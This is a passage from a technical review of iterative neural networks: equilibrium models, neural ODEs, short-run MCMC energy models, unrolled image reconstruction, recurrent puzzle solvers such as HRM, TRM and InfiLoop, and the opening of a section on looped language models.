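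On CIFAR-10, reusing Broyden's estimate cut training from 14.6 hours to 6.7 and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.0%. The phantom gradient was 1.7 times as fast as the standard method and reached 93.4%. Both approximations did better than the full backward solver, perhaps because the full solver was working from an unfinished state. Nguyen and Mauch also mention that noise in the gradient can help training. They did not study cases where the forward solver fails to converge within its iteration cap, which could make the reused estimate badly wrong.

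Results for Jacobian-free backpropagation differ between studies. Nguyen and Mauch found it almost as accurate as the standard method, at 91.6%, but in Sato and Iiduka's experiments it reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 88.1%. It also reduced accuracy in their contractive models, where in theory it should work best.

McCallum and colleagues instead compute the exact gradient of the steps that the solver took. Their solver keeps two copies of the state and updates them in turn, so that simple algebra can undo each step. Memory use stays constant because the backward pass recreates the earlier states from the last one. On WikiText-103, the model reached a perplexity of 23.4 with 8 evaluations of f and 23.2 with 12, compared with 24.0 for the original equilibrium transformer with 30. The solver and the gradient both changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the exact gradient contributed.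 As with learned optimizers, an exact gradient doesn't correct a loss that covers only the iterations up to the cap.

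## Networks that learn their solver's error: differential equations, samplers and image reconstruction

The equilibrium models that Ramzi and colleagues tested performed little or no worse when their solvers ran for longer. Other networks get worse when their computation is more exact, because their weights have adapted to the error that the training procedure leaves. This happens in networks built on differential equations, some image generators, and networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements.

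### Neural differential equations

A layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input, turning z into z + f(z). A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the stack of layers with continuous motion. The network f gives the velocity, dz/dt = f(z), and the output is z at time 1. A computer can only approximate this motion. The simplest solver, Euler's method, divides the time into steps of length h and replaces z with z + h·f(z) at each step.

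Doubling the number of steps halves the length of each one, so the solver still stops at time 1, the end point used in training, but with a smaller error. If the network represents a continuous flow, its answers should remain accurate with the shorter steps.

A network trained with large solver steps may fail when run with a more accurate solver. With velocity f(z) = −2z and a single step of length 1, Euler's method sends 1 to −1 and −1 to 1. Four steps of length ¼ send 1 to 0.0625, and the exact flow sends it to 0.135. Exact solutions cannot swap places because their paths would have to cross, and only one path passes through each point at a given time. A classifier trained on the swapped outputs therefore receives values with the wrong sign from every accurate solver.

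Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *ResNet After All?*, produced the same effect by training. Their network had to classify points on three concentric circles, with the inner and outer circles in one class. When trained with steps of ½, it reached very high accuracy. But the computed paths of the two classes crossed, and the classifier relied on the crossings, so accuracy dropped sharply when they tested it with smaller steps. A network trained with small steps was just as accurate and kept its accuracy under finer solvers.

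The error can also be useful without any crossing. In a hand-built example, four points move outwards on a path that turns faster and faster, and each step adds a small error to the rotation. Steps of about 0.003 are still too coarse to follow the path accurately, and the accumulated error leaves the two classes on opposite sides of a straight line. With steps of about 0.0003, no straight line separates them.

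Accuracy under the training solver showed no clear dependence on step size, so it does not reveal the problem. Ott and colleagues instead test the finished network with smaller steps and with more accurate solvers, such as the midpoint method and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. If accuracy stays the same, they accept the network as a continuous flow. The largest Euler step that passed this test corresponded to between 65 and 129 evaluations of f on the circles and between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 network was deliberately simple and classified only about 55% of images correctly.

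One finer solver is not always enough for this test. Ott and colleagues construct a flow whose computed paths do not cross at a step size of 1, cross at ½, and no longer cross at smaller steps. A network can also pass the test without having found the right equation. An earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), used data from a simulated particle that rolls into one of three valleys. The trained network could predict the valley, but its velocity field only pushed the classes into different regions and had no resting points where the valleys should be.

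Their remedy adjusts the step size during training. Every 50 updates, it compares the network's accuracy on one batch under the training solver and under a more exact one. If the two accuracies differ by more than 10 percentage points, it halves the step size. Otherwise it increases the step size by 10%. The step size therefore keeps oscillating, growing until the network starts to rely on the solver's error, then shrinking until training removes that reliance. On CIFAR-10 the method averaged 21.9 evaluations per update, including the checks, and reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for the best step size from a grid search. The earlier version also reports slightly lower accuracy elsewhere, such as 95.6% instead of 96.5% on MNIST. Since a gap of up to 10 points counts as agreement, the method ensures only rough independence from the solver.

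Such checks are still needed with an adaptive solver, which chooses its own steps to meet an error tolerance. Ott and colleagues found the same dependence when the tolerance was too loose. These solvers can badly underestimate their error when the velocity changes abruptly, and the velocity field changes throughout training.

Making an ordinary residual network deeper also does not guarantee that it approximates a continuous flow. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) bounds the distance between the network's states and those of the matching neural ODE. The bound does not shrink to zero with depth if the layers' corrections change abruptly from one layer to the next.

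### Short-run sampling

An energy-based model assigns every image x an energy U(x) and gives it a probability proportional to e^(−U(x)), so low-energy images are likely. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. To draw a sample, Langevin dynamics starts from some image and repeatedly moves it a little downhill in energy while adding random noise:

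x → x − (ε²/2)·∇U(x) + ε·noise

After enough sampling steps, the images follow the model's distribution, but realistic images can require far too many steps to repeat at every weight update. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) therefore start from fresh random noise each time, stop after K steps and update the weights as if the samples followed the model's distribution. Researchers make a similar approximation when they train equilibrium models by applying the implicit gradient formula to a state that has not converged.

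With K = 100, generated images of faces had a Fréchet distance of 23.0 from real photographs, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, a widely used generator. This distance compares image statistics measured by a recognition network, and lower is better.

The learned energy adapts closely to K. In models trained on CIFAR-10, the average size of the energy gradient fell from 7.78 at K = 5 to 0.49 at K = 100, while the product of gradient size and K stayed between 38 and 49. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, explains that this happens because training tunes the gradient so that K steps cover the distance from noise to realistic images in a nearly straight line.

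Lengthening the training chains from K = 25 to K = 100 improved the CIFAR-10 images, lowering the Fréchet distance from 92.1 to 63.8. But shorter chains needed more noise added to the training images to keep training stable. With the same noise as the K = 25 model, the K = 100 model scored 83.2, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the lower noise that longer chains permitted.

When the companion paper ran the chains for much longer than in training, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, with far lower energy than real photographs. The same happened with every earlier model of this kind that the paper examined. The model gives most of its probability to images unlike anything in its training data, and a short chain produces good images only because it stops before reaching them.

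### Why the best samples appear at the trained length

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models* that the match between sample quality and K, the length of the chains used in training, follows from the training rule. The weights stop changing when the average of ∂U/∂θ over the generated samples equals its average over the data. Those samples come from chains of length K, so training makes the equality hold for chains of that length with the same starting distribution and update rule, but not necessarily for longer chains.

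Their solvable case has a single variable with energy ½Jx². If a chain starts with variance v₀ and runs for time k, its variance is

v(k) = v₀e^(−2Jk) + (1 − e^(−2Jk))/J.

Suppose the data have variance 1, so the correct J is 1, and the chains start from broader noise with v₀ = 4. Training adjusts J until v(k) = 1. Solving that equation for four training lengths gives:

| Training length k | Learned J | Variance at k | Variance at 2k | Long-run variance |
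|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A short chain needs a steep energy to narrow the initial noise quickly, and the distribution keeps narrowing after time k. The long-run distribution is then too narrow, much as the long image chains end at energies that are too low. If the chains all start at 0 instead, the added noise alone gives them a variance of only 2k. For k below 0.5, that variance is too small and no valid J can raise it enough, so training diverges.

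Before training has finished, the best sampling time can differ from k, but it moves towards k as the weights settle. Agoritsas and colleagues observed this convergence in larger models too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 150 steps produced its best images after 150 sampling steps. A model of 49 interacting binary variables, trained with 5 steps, best matched the correlations in its data after 5 sampling steps.

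### Making long chains work

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, the remedy is to make the training chains converge. Chains started from noise needed about 20,000 steps per update. Persistent chains needed 500 because they continued from images produced at earlier updates, so each chain grew long over the course of training. The researchers kept a bank of 10,000 such images and advanced 100 of them at each update.

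They also had to set the noise in the Langevin steps carefully, because if it is too weak, the chain behaves like gradient descent and training can again fit the energy to the path instead of the final distribution. A step size ε of 0.015 worked for 32×32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1. The resulting models were the first of their kind whose long-run samples looked realistic.

Other methods avoid Markov chains during training. Song and Kingma (2021) describe two in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. Score matching fits the gradient of the log-probability, and noise-contrastive estimation trains the model to distinguish data from noise. *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (2025) proposes a method that still samples but replaces the slow sequential chain with a parallel sampler. The method applies to Boltzmann machines, which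 are energy-based models of binary variables, including a type whose connections had made parallel sampling difficult.

### Image reconstruction

A magnetic resonance scanner can finish sooner if it takes fewer measurements, but many different images then fit the data. The measurements are y = Ax + noise, where x is the unknown image and A describes the scanner. A classical solver alternates between making x fit the measurements and making it look plausible. A learned version trains a network R to do the second part:

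x → R(x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax))

The term in brackets moves x towards agreement with y by a step of size η, so every iteration uses the input y again. An unrolled network repeats this rule a fixed number of times, typically 5 to 10, and its training loss depends only on the last image.

Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, trained unrolled networks for 10 iterations and compared them with equilibrium versions of the same update rules. In training, the equilibrium versions ran for up to 100 forward iterations, stopping early if the relative change fell below 0.001. At test time, the unrolled networks worked well only at 10 iterations, and further iterations caused severe artifacts. The equilibrium versions kept improving over a broad range of iterations and still gave good images after more than a hundred. Training a short unrolled network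 and then running it to convergence, which would have avoided the harder equilibrium training, worked poorly.

Each network also ran at its intended stopping point on five tasks, with three update rules per task. The equilibrium version was more accurate than the unrolled version in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was a scan with one-eighth of the usual measurements, where one unrolled network had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.82 decibels and its equilibrium counterpart had 31.38. A gain of 1 decibel means about 21% less squared error.

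For scans with a quarter of the measurements, the same update rule gave these results:

| Method | Time per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, 10 iterations | 0.25 s | 32.49 dB |
| Equilibrium, plain repetition | 1.22 s | 31.86 dB |
| Equilibrium, Anderson acceleration | 1.17 s | 33.66 dB |
| Equilibrium, Broyden's method | 1.85 s | 33.61 dB |

Anderson acceleration combines several recent states, weighting them to minimize their combined residual. The equilibrium network had a 24% lower squared error than the unrolled one when it used this method, but the full solve took almost five times as long. With plain repetition, the equilibrium network was both slower and less accurate than the unrolled one. Gilton and colleagues changed the solver in both training and testing, so their table doesn't show which change caused the difference.

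They prove that the iteration converges under conditions on R, η and A. For the rule above, the proof also requires that every change to the image alter the scanner's measurements. Scans with missing measurements violate this condition, since many images fit the same data. In experiments, the networks still appeared to converge on these scans.

Later work has kept the equilibrium approach and improved its training and speed. In *Equivariant Deep Equilibrium Models for Imaging Inverse Problems*, Mehta, Kitichotkul and colleagues (2025) used symmetries of the images to train equilibrium networks without correct images to compare against. The full implicit gradient gave better results than Jacobian-free backpropagation, as Sato and Iiduka also found in image classification. *i-DEQ* (2026) adds inertia, so each step carries over part of the previous one. This substantially reduced the number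 of iterations needed to reach the fixed point without lowering image quality.

### When a fixed number of steps is a legitimate design

Nijkamp and colleagues call their short chain "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but defend using it. After training, they discard the energy function and keep the 100-step procedure as a generator that turns noise into images. This generator is effectively a residual network with 100 layers. Under this view, there is no more reason to run extra sampling steps than to apply a network's last layer twice.

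Such a generator even benefits from failing to converge, because its output still depends on the initial noise, whereas a converged chain's output does not. This dependence made it possible to blend two images smoothly by blending their starting noise, and to search for the noise that reproduces a given photograph. On faces, the squared error of these reproductions was 0.027 per pixel, compared with 0.036 for DCGAN. Path dependence, which harmed the networks of Anil and colleagues at greater depths, is useful here because the chain always runs for the same number of steps.

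The same weights can produce good samples and still mislead someone who wants to interpret the energy. Researchers infer the structure of proteins, for example, by reading the interactions between parts from the learned weights of an energy-based model. Agoritsas and colleagues tested this use with the 49 binary variables, whose true interactions they knew. Training with 1 step gave samples as good as training with 50, provided each model ran for its own trained length. But the interactions learned with 1 step were very inaccurate, while training with 2 or more steps could still recover useful information about the true interactions.

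Ott and colleagues likewise see no harm in a neural ODE's paths crossing if only accuracy matters. The crossings become a defect when someone replaces the solver after training or relies on a theorem about continuous flows, for instance to make the network more robust. An unrolled reconstruction network is a reasonable choice for a clinic that always runs 10 iterations and needs an image in a quarter of a second, but running it for longer cannot produce a better image of a difficult case.

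## Puzzle solvers and the test of path independence

The route through a large maze is usually longer than through a small one, so a solver that works step by step needs more steps to find it. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network could learn such a procedure from small puzzles and then solve larger ones by running for longer. Here, unlike in clinical image reconstruction, the network is designed to run for extra iterations.

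### From small puzzles to large ones

The networks repeat one block of four convolutional layers, each of which combines every position with its neighbors. In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. In the maze task, the network marks the shortest route from start to finish. In the chess task, it picks the best move, and it is trained on puzzles that human players find easy and tested on harder ones.

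At their trained depth, the recurrent networks did only slightly better on harder problems than ordinary networks with the same number of layers. Recurrent networks trained with 10 iterations on 32-bit strings solved 31% of 40-bit strings, while the ordinary networks solved 25%. When run for more iterations, the recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. Networks trained with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and running them for five more iterations raised this to over 70%. The gains in chess were modest.

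These figures depend on a stopping rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration where the network was most confident, so the figures leave out some of what happens later. In one of their examples, a network trained for six iterations found the right route at the seventh, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran such networks for much longer. The original design's accuracy peaked at 94.6% after 42 iterations on 48-bit strings and at 85.6% after 40 iterations on 13×13 mazes, then fell steeply in both tasks. They called this decline overthinking. Accuracy also fell on 24-bit strings, which are easier than the training data, so problem difficulty cannot be the only cause.

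### Input injection and random starting states

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They added input injection, so the network receives the original puzzle at every iteration, and they changed the loss so that training no longer always starts from the same state. With a maximum of 30 iterations, each training update works as follows:

1. Choose a random number n from 0 to 29 and run n iterations without recording gradients.
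2. Choose a random number k from 1 to 30 − n and run k more iterations from the resulting state.
3. Compare the answer with the solution, and send the gradient back through the last k iterations only.
4. Run the full 30 iterations from the beginning and add the ordinary loss, with a weight chosen separately for each task.

The network therefore has to improve states it produced itself, and it can't easily learn behavior specific to one iteration. The table gives the peak accuracy of each version after training on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the easiest 600,000 chess puzzles.

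| Version | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Random starting states only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Input injection only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

The longest strings need extra iterations because each iteration can move information only a limited distance. With input injection, one iteration has five convolutional layers, and each layer moves information by at most one position. Thirty iterations can therefore carry it about 150 positions, but the last bit of a 512-bit string depends on the first, 511 positions away. That information needs at least 100 iterations to arrive, whatever the weights are. For a 32-bit string, six are enough, so a network trained for 30 iterations could finish early, and some of the scored iterations can train it to keep a finished answer.

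On strings, the random starting states mainly reduced the number of iterations needed for peak accuracy, from 466 to 237. On mazes, they also raised accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues instead gave later iterations a larger weight in the loss to discourage long runs. Those networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

They also replaced the network's state after 50 iterations with the state from a different maze. Networks with both changes always recovered and solved the maze in their input, taking about 29 iterations on average, while those without input injection never did. The best networks also kept working when run for very many iterations. They solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures were wrong by a single pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze after 20,000 iterations.

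None of these differences was visible at the trained size and depth. On new 32-bit strings, every version scored at least 97.7%, and so did an ordinary network without repeated weights. The averages leave out runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training data, including about half of the chess runs.

### The Asymptotic Alignment score

Anil and colleagues proposed the path independence hypothesis as a general explanation for these results. It predicts that, among networks that fit their training data, path-independent ones make better use of extra iterations. The hypothesis is limited to networks that fit the data because a network that always gives the same output is path independent but useless.

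To measure the property, they exchange states between inputs, much as Bansal and colleagues did with mazes. For two inputs, the Asymptotic Alignment score works like this:

1. Start both inputs, x₁ and x₂, from a state of zeros and run the network for a long time. Call the final states a₁ and a₂.
2. Run the network again on x₁, starting from a₂, and on x₂, starting from a₁. Call the new final states b₁ and b₂.
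3. Calculate the cosine similarity between a₁ and b₁, which is a₁·b₁/(‖a₁‖‖b₁‖), and between a₂ and b₂. The score is their average.

The highest possible score is 1, which means that the final states point in the same direction whichever state the network started from. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), a rule that adds the input to the state at each of ten steps ends at (10, 0) and (0, 10) in the first run. After the exchange, it ends at (10, 10) for both inputs, so the score is 0.71. The rule (z + x)/2 ends very close to x both times, so its score is almost exactly 1.

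A high score could mean only that the exchanged states were too similar to change the final state. Anil and colleagues therefore used an optimizer to search for starting states, however extreme, that would lead to a different final state.

| Task | Network | Score | Accuracy | Score after search | Accuracy after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 mazes | Path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
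| 13×13 mazes | Path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 64-bit strings | Path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 64-bit strings | Path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The search could not move the path-independent networks away from the right answer, which supports the score as a measure. The table is weaker evidence that path independence causes accuracy, because the networks differ in other ways. On the strings, for example, the path-dependent network trained with 15 iterations and ran for at most 11 in the test, where it did best, while the path-independent one trained with 32 and could run for 500.

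A larger comparison varied the trained depth, learning rate, solver and method of calculating gradients. When the networks ran for long enough, higher scores went with higher accuracy. Because this was only a correlation, Anil and colleagues also retrained 12 prefix-sum configurations with changes meant to alter path independence directly.

Two changes to training were meant to raise the path independence score. The first started the network from random noise on half of the training examples and from zeros on the rest, and the second varied the number of iterations at random. Both raised the score and improved accuracy, including on strings longer than those in training. A third change penalized the network for reaching similar final states from different starting states on the same input, and it lowered both the score and accuracy. These results make it much more plausible that path independence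 improves accuracy, although starting from noise or varying the number of iterations may also help in ways that the score does not measure.

### Convergence in training is not necessary

Anil and colleagues found that a network can be path independent without reaching a fixed point during training. They trained two equilibrium models on 9×9 mazes, one with the full implicit gradient and one with the phantom gradient, which takes less compute.

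| Gradient | Residual, 9×9 | Accuracy, 9×9 | Residual, 25×25 | Accuracy, 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 11.83 | 99.96% | 0.016 | 99.88% |
| Full implicit | 1.4 | 99.99% | 0.011 | 100% |

On mazes of the size it trained on, the phantom model's state was still changing a lot, but its score was 0.96. It also solved nearly all of the larger mazes. The residuals are not scaled by the size of the state, so 11.83 doesn't show how large the change was relative to the state.

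More surprisingly, some networks trained for only five steps, with half of the examples starting from noise, reached perfect accuracy when they ran for many more steps. At five steps, they were far from settling and did poorly even on problems like those in training. Training for a few steps therefore does not always produce a rule that works only for that number of steps. These networks seem to have learned from the random starts to make progress from many different states, although five steps were too few to finish.

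A fixed point isn't necessary at test time either. One maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states when it applied its update rule directly, and in a different cycle with Broyden's method. It solved more than 99.9% of the mazes in both cases. The answer can stay the same while the internal state keeps changing, because the output layer can give the same answer for several states.

### Why the input has to return

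Without input injection, the input only sets the starting state, so a path-independent network can only compute a constant. A path-dependent network might avoid this limit by having several fixed points, with the input determining which one it reaches.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves that this escape is very limited. A fixed point solves f(z) − z = 0, which has as many equations as unknowns. For almost every choice of weights, the Jacobian of f has no eigenvalue exactly equal to 1 at any solution, so the solutions are isolated points and cannot form a continuous family. If normalization also keeps the state within a bounded region, there are only finitely many. The input can then only determine which of a fixed, finite set of long-run outputs the network produces.

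For example, the rule (3z − z³)/2 has stable fixed points at −1 and 1. Starting from 0.2 or 0.9, it ends at 1, and from −0.2 it ends at −1, so the result retains only the sign of the input. Even this choice between two fixed points is hard to train, because the effect of a small change in the starting state shrinks towards zero as the run converges, and the training signal shrinks with it.

With input injection, the equation becomes f(z, x) − z = 0, and its solution changes smoothly with x. The rate of change is (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x, which generally isn't zero and contains the same inverse as the gradient of an equilibrium model.

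Labovich tested small one-layer transformers on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums. On prefix sums, networks trained on 32-bit strings without injection solved no 512-bit strings. The state grows with the string, so fixed points learned at one length help little at another. In Sudoku and chess, where the board size is fixed, networks without injection had some success but did worse than the best networks with it.

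Injection alone was often not enough. Normalizing the state at the end of every loop improved the best result by 13 points on Sudoku and by 4.5 on chess. Without normalization, the stable region of the weights is narrow, and a high learning rate can push the weights out of it during training. One unnormalized design kept a direct path from each state to the next, as ordinary deep networks do, and never settled to a fixed point on Sudoku.

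Labovich treats these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They describe what happens close to a fixed point, but not whether a run gets that close or whether the fixed point holds the right answer. The maze network of Anil and colleagues can keep its answer while its state cycles, a case that the framework excludes from its definition of success.

### Small recursive reasoners

From 2025 on, researchers applied repeated networks to much harder puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two modules, one fast and one slow. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting context.

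The Sudoku-Extreme dataset provides 1,000 training puzzles, which developers multiply by shuffling digits and rows. A conventional solver program has to backtrack from a wrong guess an average of 22 times per puzzle. HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles.

Training divides each run into segments. After a segment, it compares the current answer with the solution, updates the weights and passes the state to the next segment without its gradient. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) writes this step as

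h_0^(j) = sg(h_T^(j−1)),

where h_T^(j−1) is the state at the end of segment j − 1 and sg, for stop-gradient, copies the value but sets its derivative to zero. The name for this procedure is deep supervision.

This saves a lot of computation. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) notes that sending every segment's loss back to the start would make the total work grow with the square of the number of segments. With 16 segments, that means 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 backward passes through a segment instead of 16. The drawback is that training doesn't reward a segment for leaving a state from which later segments can succeed, as in the two-segment example for learned optimizers. But each segment does train on a state that the network produced itself, as it would with the random starts of Bansal and colleagues.

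HRM also truncates backpropagation within each segment, so that only the last update of each module receives a gradient, as in Jacobian-free backpropagation. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, objects that only four updates come before those two. Even in the longer run that the HRM paper plots, the residuals remain well above zero.

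Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps a current answer and a separate working state. Each segment has three rounds of updates. The first two run without gradients, and the gradient covers all seven updates of the third. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles this way, but only 56.5% when the gradient covered just the end of the third round, as in HRM. The forward computation was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the gradient.

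Replacing the updates with a solver that searches for a true fixed point made training slower and the results worse. More updates per segment helped only up to a point, and accuracy was 84.2% with four rounds of nine updates.

### What the re-analyses found

HRM attracted wide attention for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks and removed parts of it one at a time in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of the results, deep supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. *Random Recursive Models* also found that deep supervision seemed to be a main driver of performance, on both Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1.

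*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a plain recurrent transformer of the same size for comparison. The transformer solved 51.4% of 500 new Sudoku puzzles after four epochs of training but 25.4% after six. A similar model, the Universal Transformer, fell from 48.4% to 9.6%. Both ran for the same number of segments throughout, so comparisons between these architectures depend heavily on the checkpoint chosen.

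The benefit of extra segments also depends on the task. An HRM trained with at most 8 segments improved on Sudoku when it could use 16, but Wang and colleagues found very little gain on ARC-AGI. They attribute this to the puzzles' solutions needing only a few transformations. HRM also solves 1,000 altered copies of each ARC-AGI test puzzle and submits the two most common answers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) note in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that it is also unclear how much of TRM's score comes from the architecture, from computation at test time or from knowledge specific to the tasks.

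Most of training also uses fewer than the maximum of 16 segments. Both models learn to predict whether their answer is correct, and when they predict that it is, training moves on to another puzzle. On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM spent fewer than two segments on the average training example, although tests use all 16. Training therefore gives the network little practice at keeping a correct answer unchanged.

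### Later loops that overwrite correct answers

In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of TRM for 72 updates of its answer, which amounts to 1,872 transformer layers. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% after all 72.

Of the empty cells the network had filled in correctly by update 36, it changed 20.9% to a wrong digit at least once in the second half of the run. After the network solved a puzzle, its state nearly settled, changing by about 3% per update, but the changes then grew back to 10%. Of the puzzles it solved, the network lost the correct solution to 19.7% within 36 updates of first reaching it. A disturbance of one part in 10,000 grew to the size of the state itself within 12 updates. By the standard of Anil and colleagues, the network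 is strongly path dependent.

Li and colleagues blame the rule that passes only the latest output to the next loop. A correct deduction survives only if every later loop happens to preserve it. Their model, InfiLoop, instead keeps a weighted average of all the outputs so far. If h_(t−1) is the average and z_t is the new output, the next state is

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t(z_t − h_(t−1)), with γ_t = e_t/(βD_(t−1) + e_t).

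Here e_t is the weight given to each output, computed as the exponential of a score that the network learns to assign. D is the running total of these weights, and β reduces the contribution of older ones. A γ of 1 would replace the state completely with the new output, as TRM does, and a γ of 0 would ignore the new output. The average needs only one extra vector and one extra number per position, however many loops have run.

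With the learned β of about 0.44, γ settles at 0.56 when scores are equal. From there, an output that scores two points higher gets a γ of 0.90, and one that scores half a point lower gets 0.44. In the trained model, γ averaged about 0.40 during the search, rose to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle and then returned to 0.56. The scorer was trained without labels for which outputs were correct, but it gave fully correct grids a median score of 7.25 and grids with 20 wrong cells a median of 2.75.

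Over the same 72 updates, InfiLoop rose to 90.9%. Only 2.4% of its correct cells changed to a wrong digit. For at least 36 more updates, it kept its solutions to all the puzzles that both it and TRM had solved. It also kept all its solutions after disturbances as large as 30% of the state.

Much of this stability comes from the averaging itself. A version trained without the learned scores mixes old and new in nearly constant proportions, and it still reached 84.1%. The comparison with TRM is also imperfect, because InfiLoop's block contains an additional convolution.

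In the standard comparison, InfiLoop solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, the highest result among the models listed. A separate study of depth used a fixed sample of puzzles and gave lower figures:

| Layers run | InfiLoop | TRM, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,872 | 90.9% | |
| 3,744 | 92.4% | |
| 24,960 | 92.74% | 83.65% |

The depth in the last row is about 50 times the 504 layers that InfiLoop uses in training. Accuracy keeps rising past 20,000 layers, as Li and colleagues report, but the final increase of about a third of a point took almost seven times the computation. It may be more important that accuracy did not fall at that depth.

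The TRM figure complicates Li and colleagues' account of overwriting. This retrained TRM scored 73.6% in the standard test and 83.65% at 24,960 layers, so it shows no sign of the decline seen in the first experiment. They do not explain the difference. A model that passes on only its latest output can evidently lose solutions, but running it for longer does not always make its results worse.

### How far the evidence from puzzles carries

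A solved Sudoku is a natural fixed point for an iterated network, because the target is the same at every step and a correct solution needs no further changes. Larger mazes and longer bit strings also take more steps to solve, so extra iterations are clearly useful for them. The benefit is less clear in chess, where the two changes by Bansal and colleagues kept accuracy from falling in long runs but raised its peak by only four points. On still harder puzzles, they found an apparent ceiling. A chess puzzle's rating measures how often people fail it, which may have little to do with how many steps a network needs.

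Sudoku also has a simple remedy for overthinking that most tasks lack. A short program can check each grid against the rules and stop the solver at the first valid one, which must be correct because every puzzle has a single solution. It then doesn't matter whether the solver would have ruined its answer by running longer. Stability matters more when nobody can check the answer, and puzzle experiments represent those cases least well.

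The alignment score might partly replace a checker. Anil and colleagues found that predictions on individual bit strings were more likely to be correct when runs from different starts ended in the same state. This test requires a second run but no known solutions. But it cannot detect when a network reaches the same wrong answer from every start. Among the Sudoku networks by Viakhirev and colleagues, the one that settled most strongly solved no puzzles.

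*DART* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is that invalid solutions far outnumber valid ones. A Sudoku with 50 empty cells has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings and only one is correct, so a rule that reliably converges must still converge to that one.

A network can solve every large maze it is tested on and still have learned the wrong rule. The mazes in these experiments are generated with a depth-first search, which leaves exactly one route between any two points. A network that only filled in dead ends would solve all such mazes at any size, but in a maze with loops it would leave several routes marked. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) that maze solvers of this kind do show goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns a goal that matches the intended one only on data like its training set. Training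 on more varied mazes removed some of the failures but did not make the networks better at harder mazes.

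## How looped language models are trained to a limited depth

Looped language models apply the methods of the puzzle networks to ordinary text, and several use the same input injection and random loop counts. But these models are much larger than the puzzle networks and train on far more data, so each extra loop takes more compute.

### The path of one token

In Huginn, each token starts as a vector of 5,280 numbers. Two entry layers, called the prelude, combine it with information from earlier tokens to produce a vector e. A state vector z starts as random noise. Each loop joins z and e end to end, uses a learned matrix to reduce the pair back to 5,280 numbers, and passes the result through four transformer layers. These layers are the update rule f, and e corresponds to the input x. After the last loop, two exit layers, called the coda, turn the state into a probability for every possible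 next token. With 32 loops, the token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

In each layer, a token also reads from earlier tokens through vectors called keys and values. During training, all tokens go through the loops together, so at loop 3 a token reads the keys and values computed for earlier tokens at loop 3.

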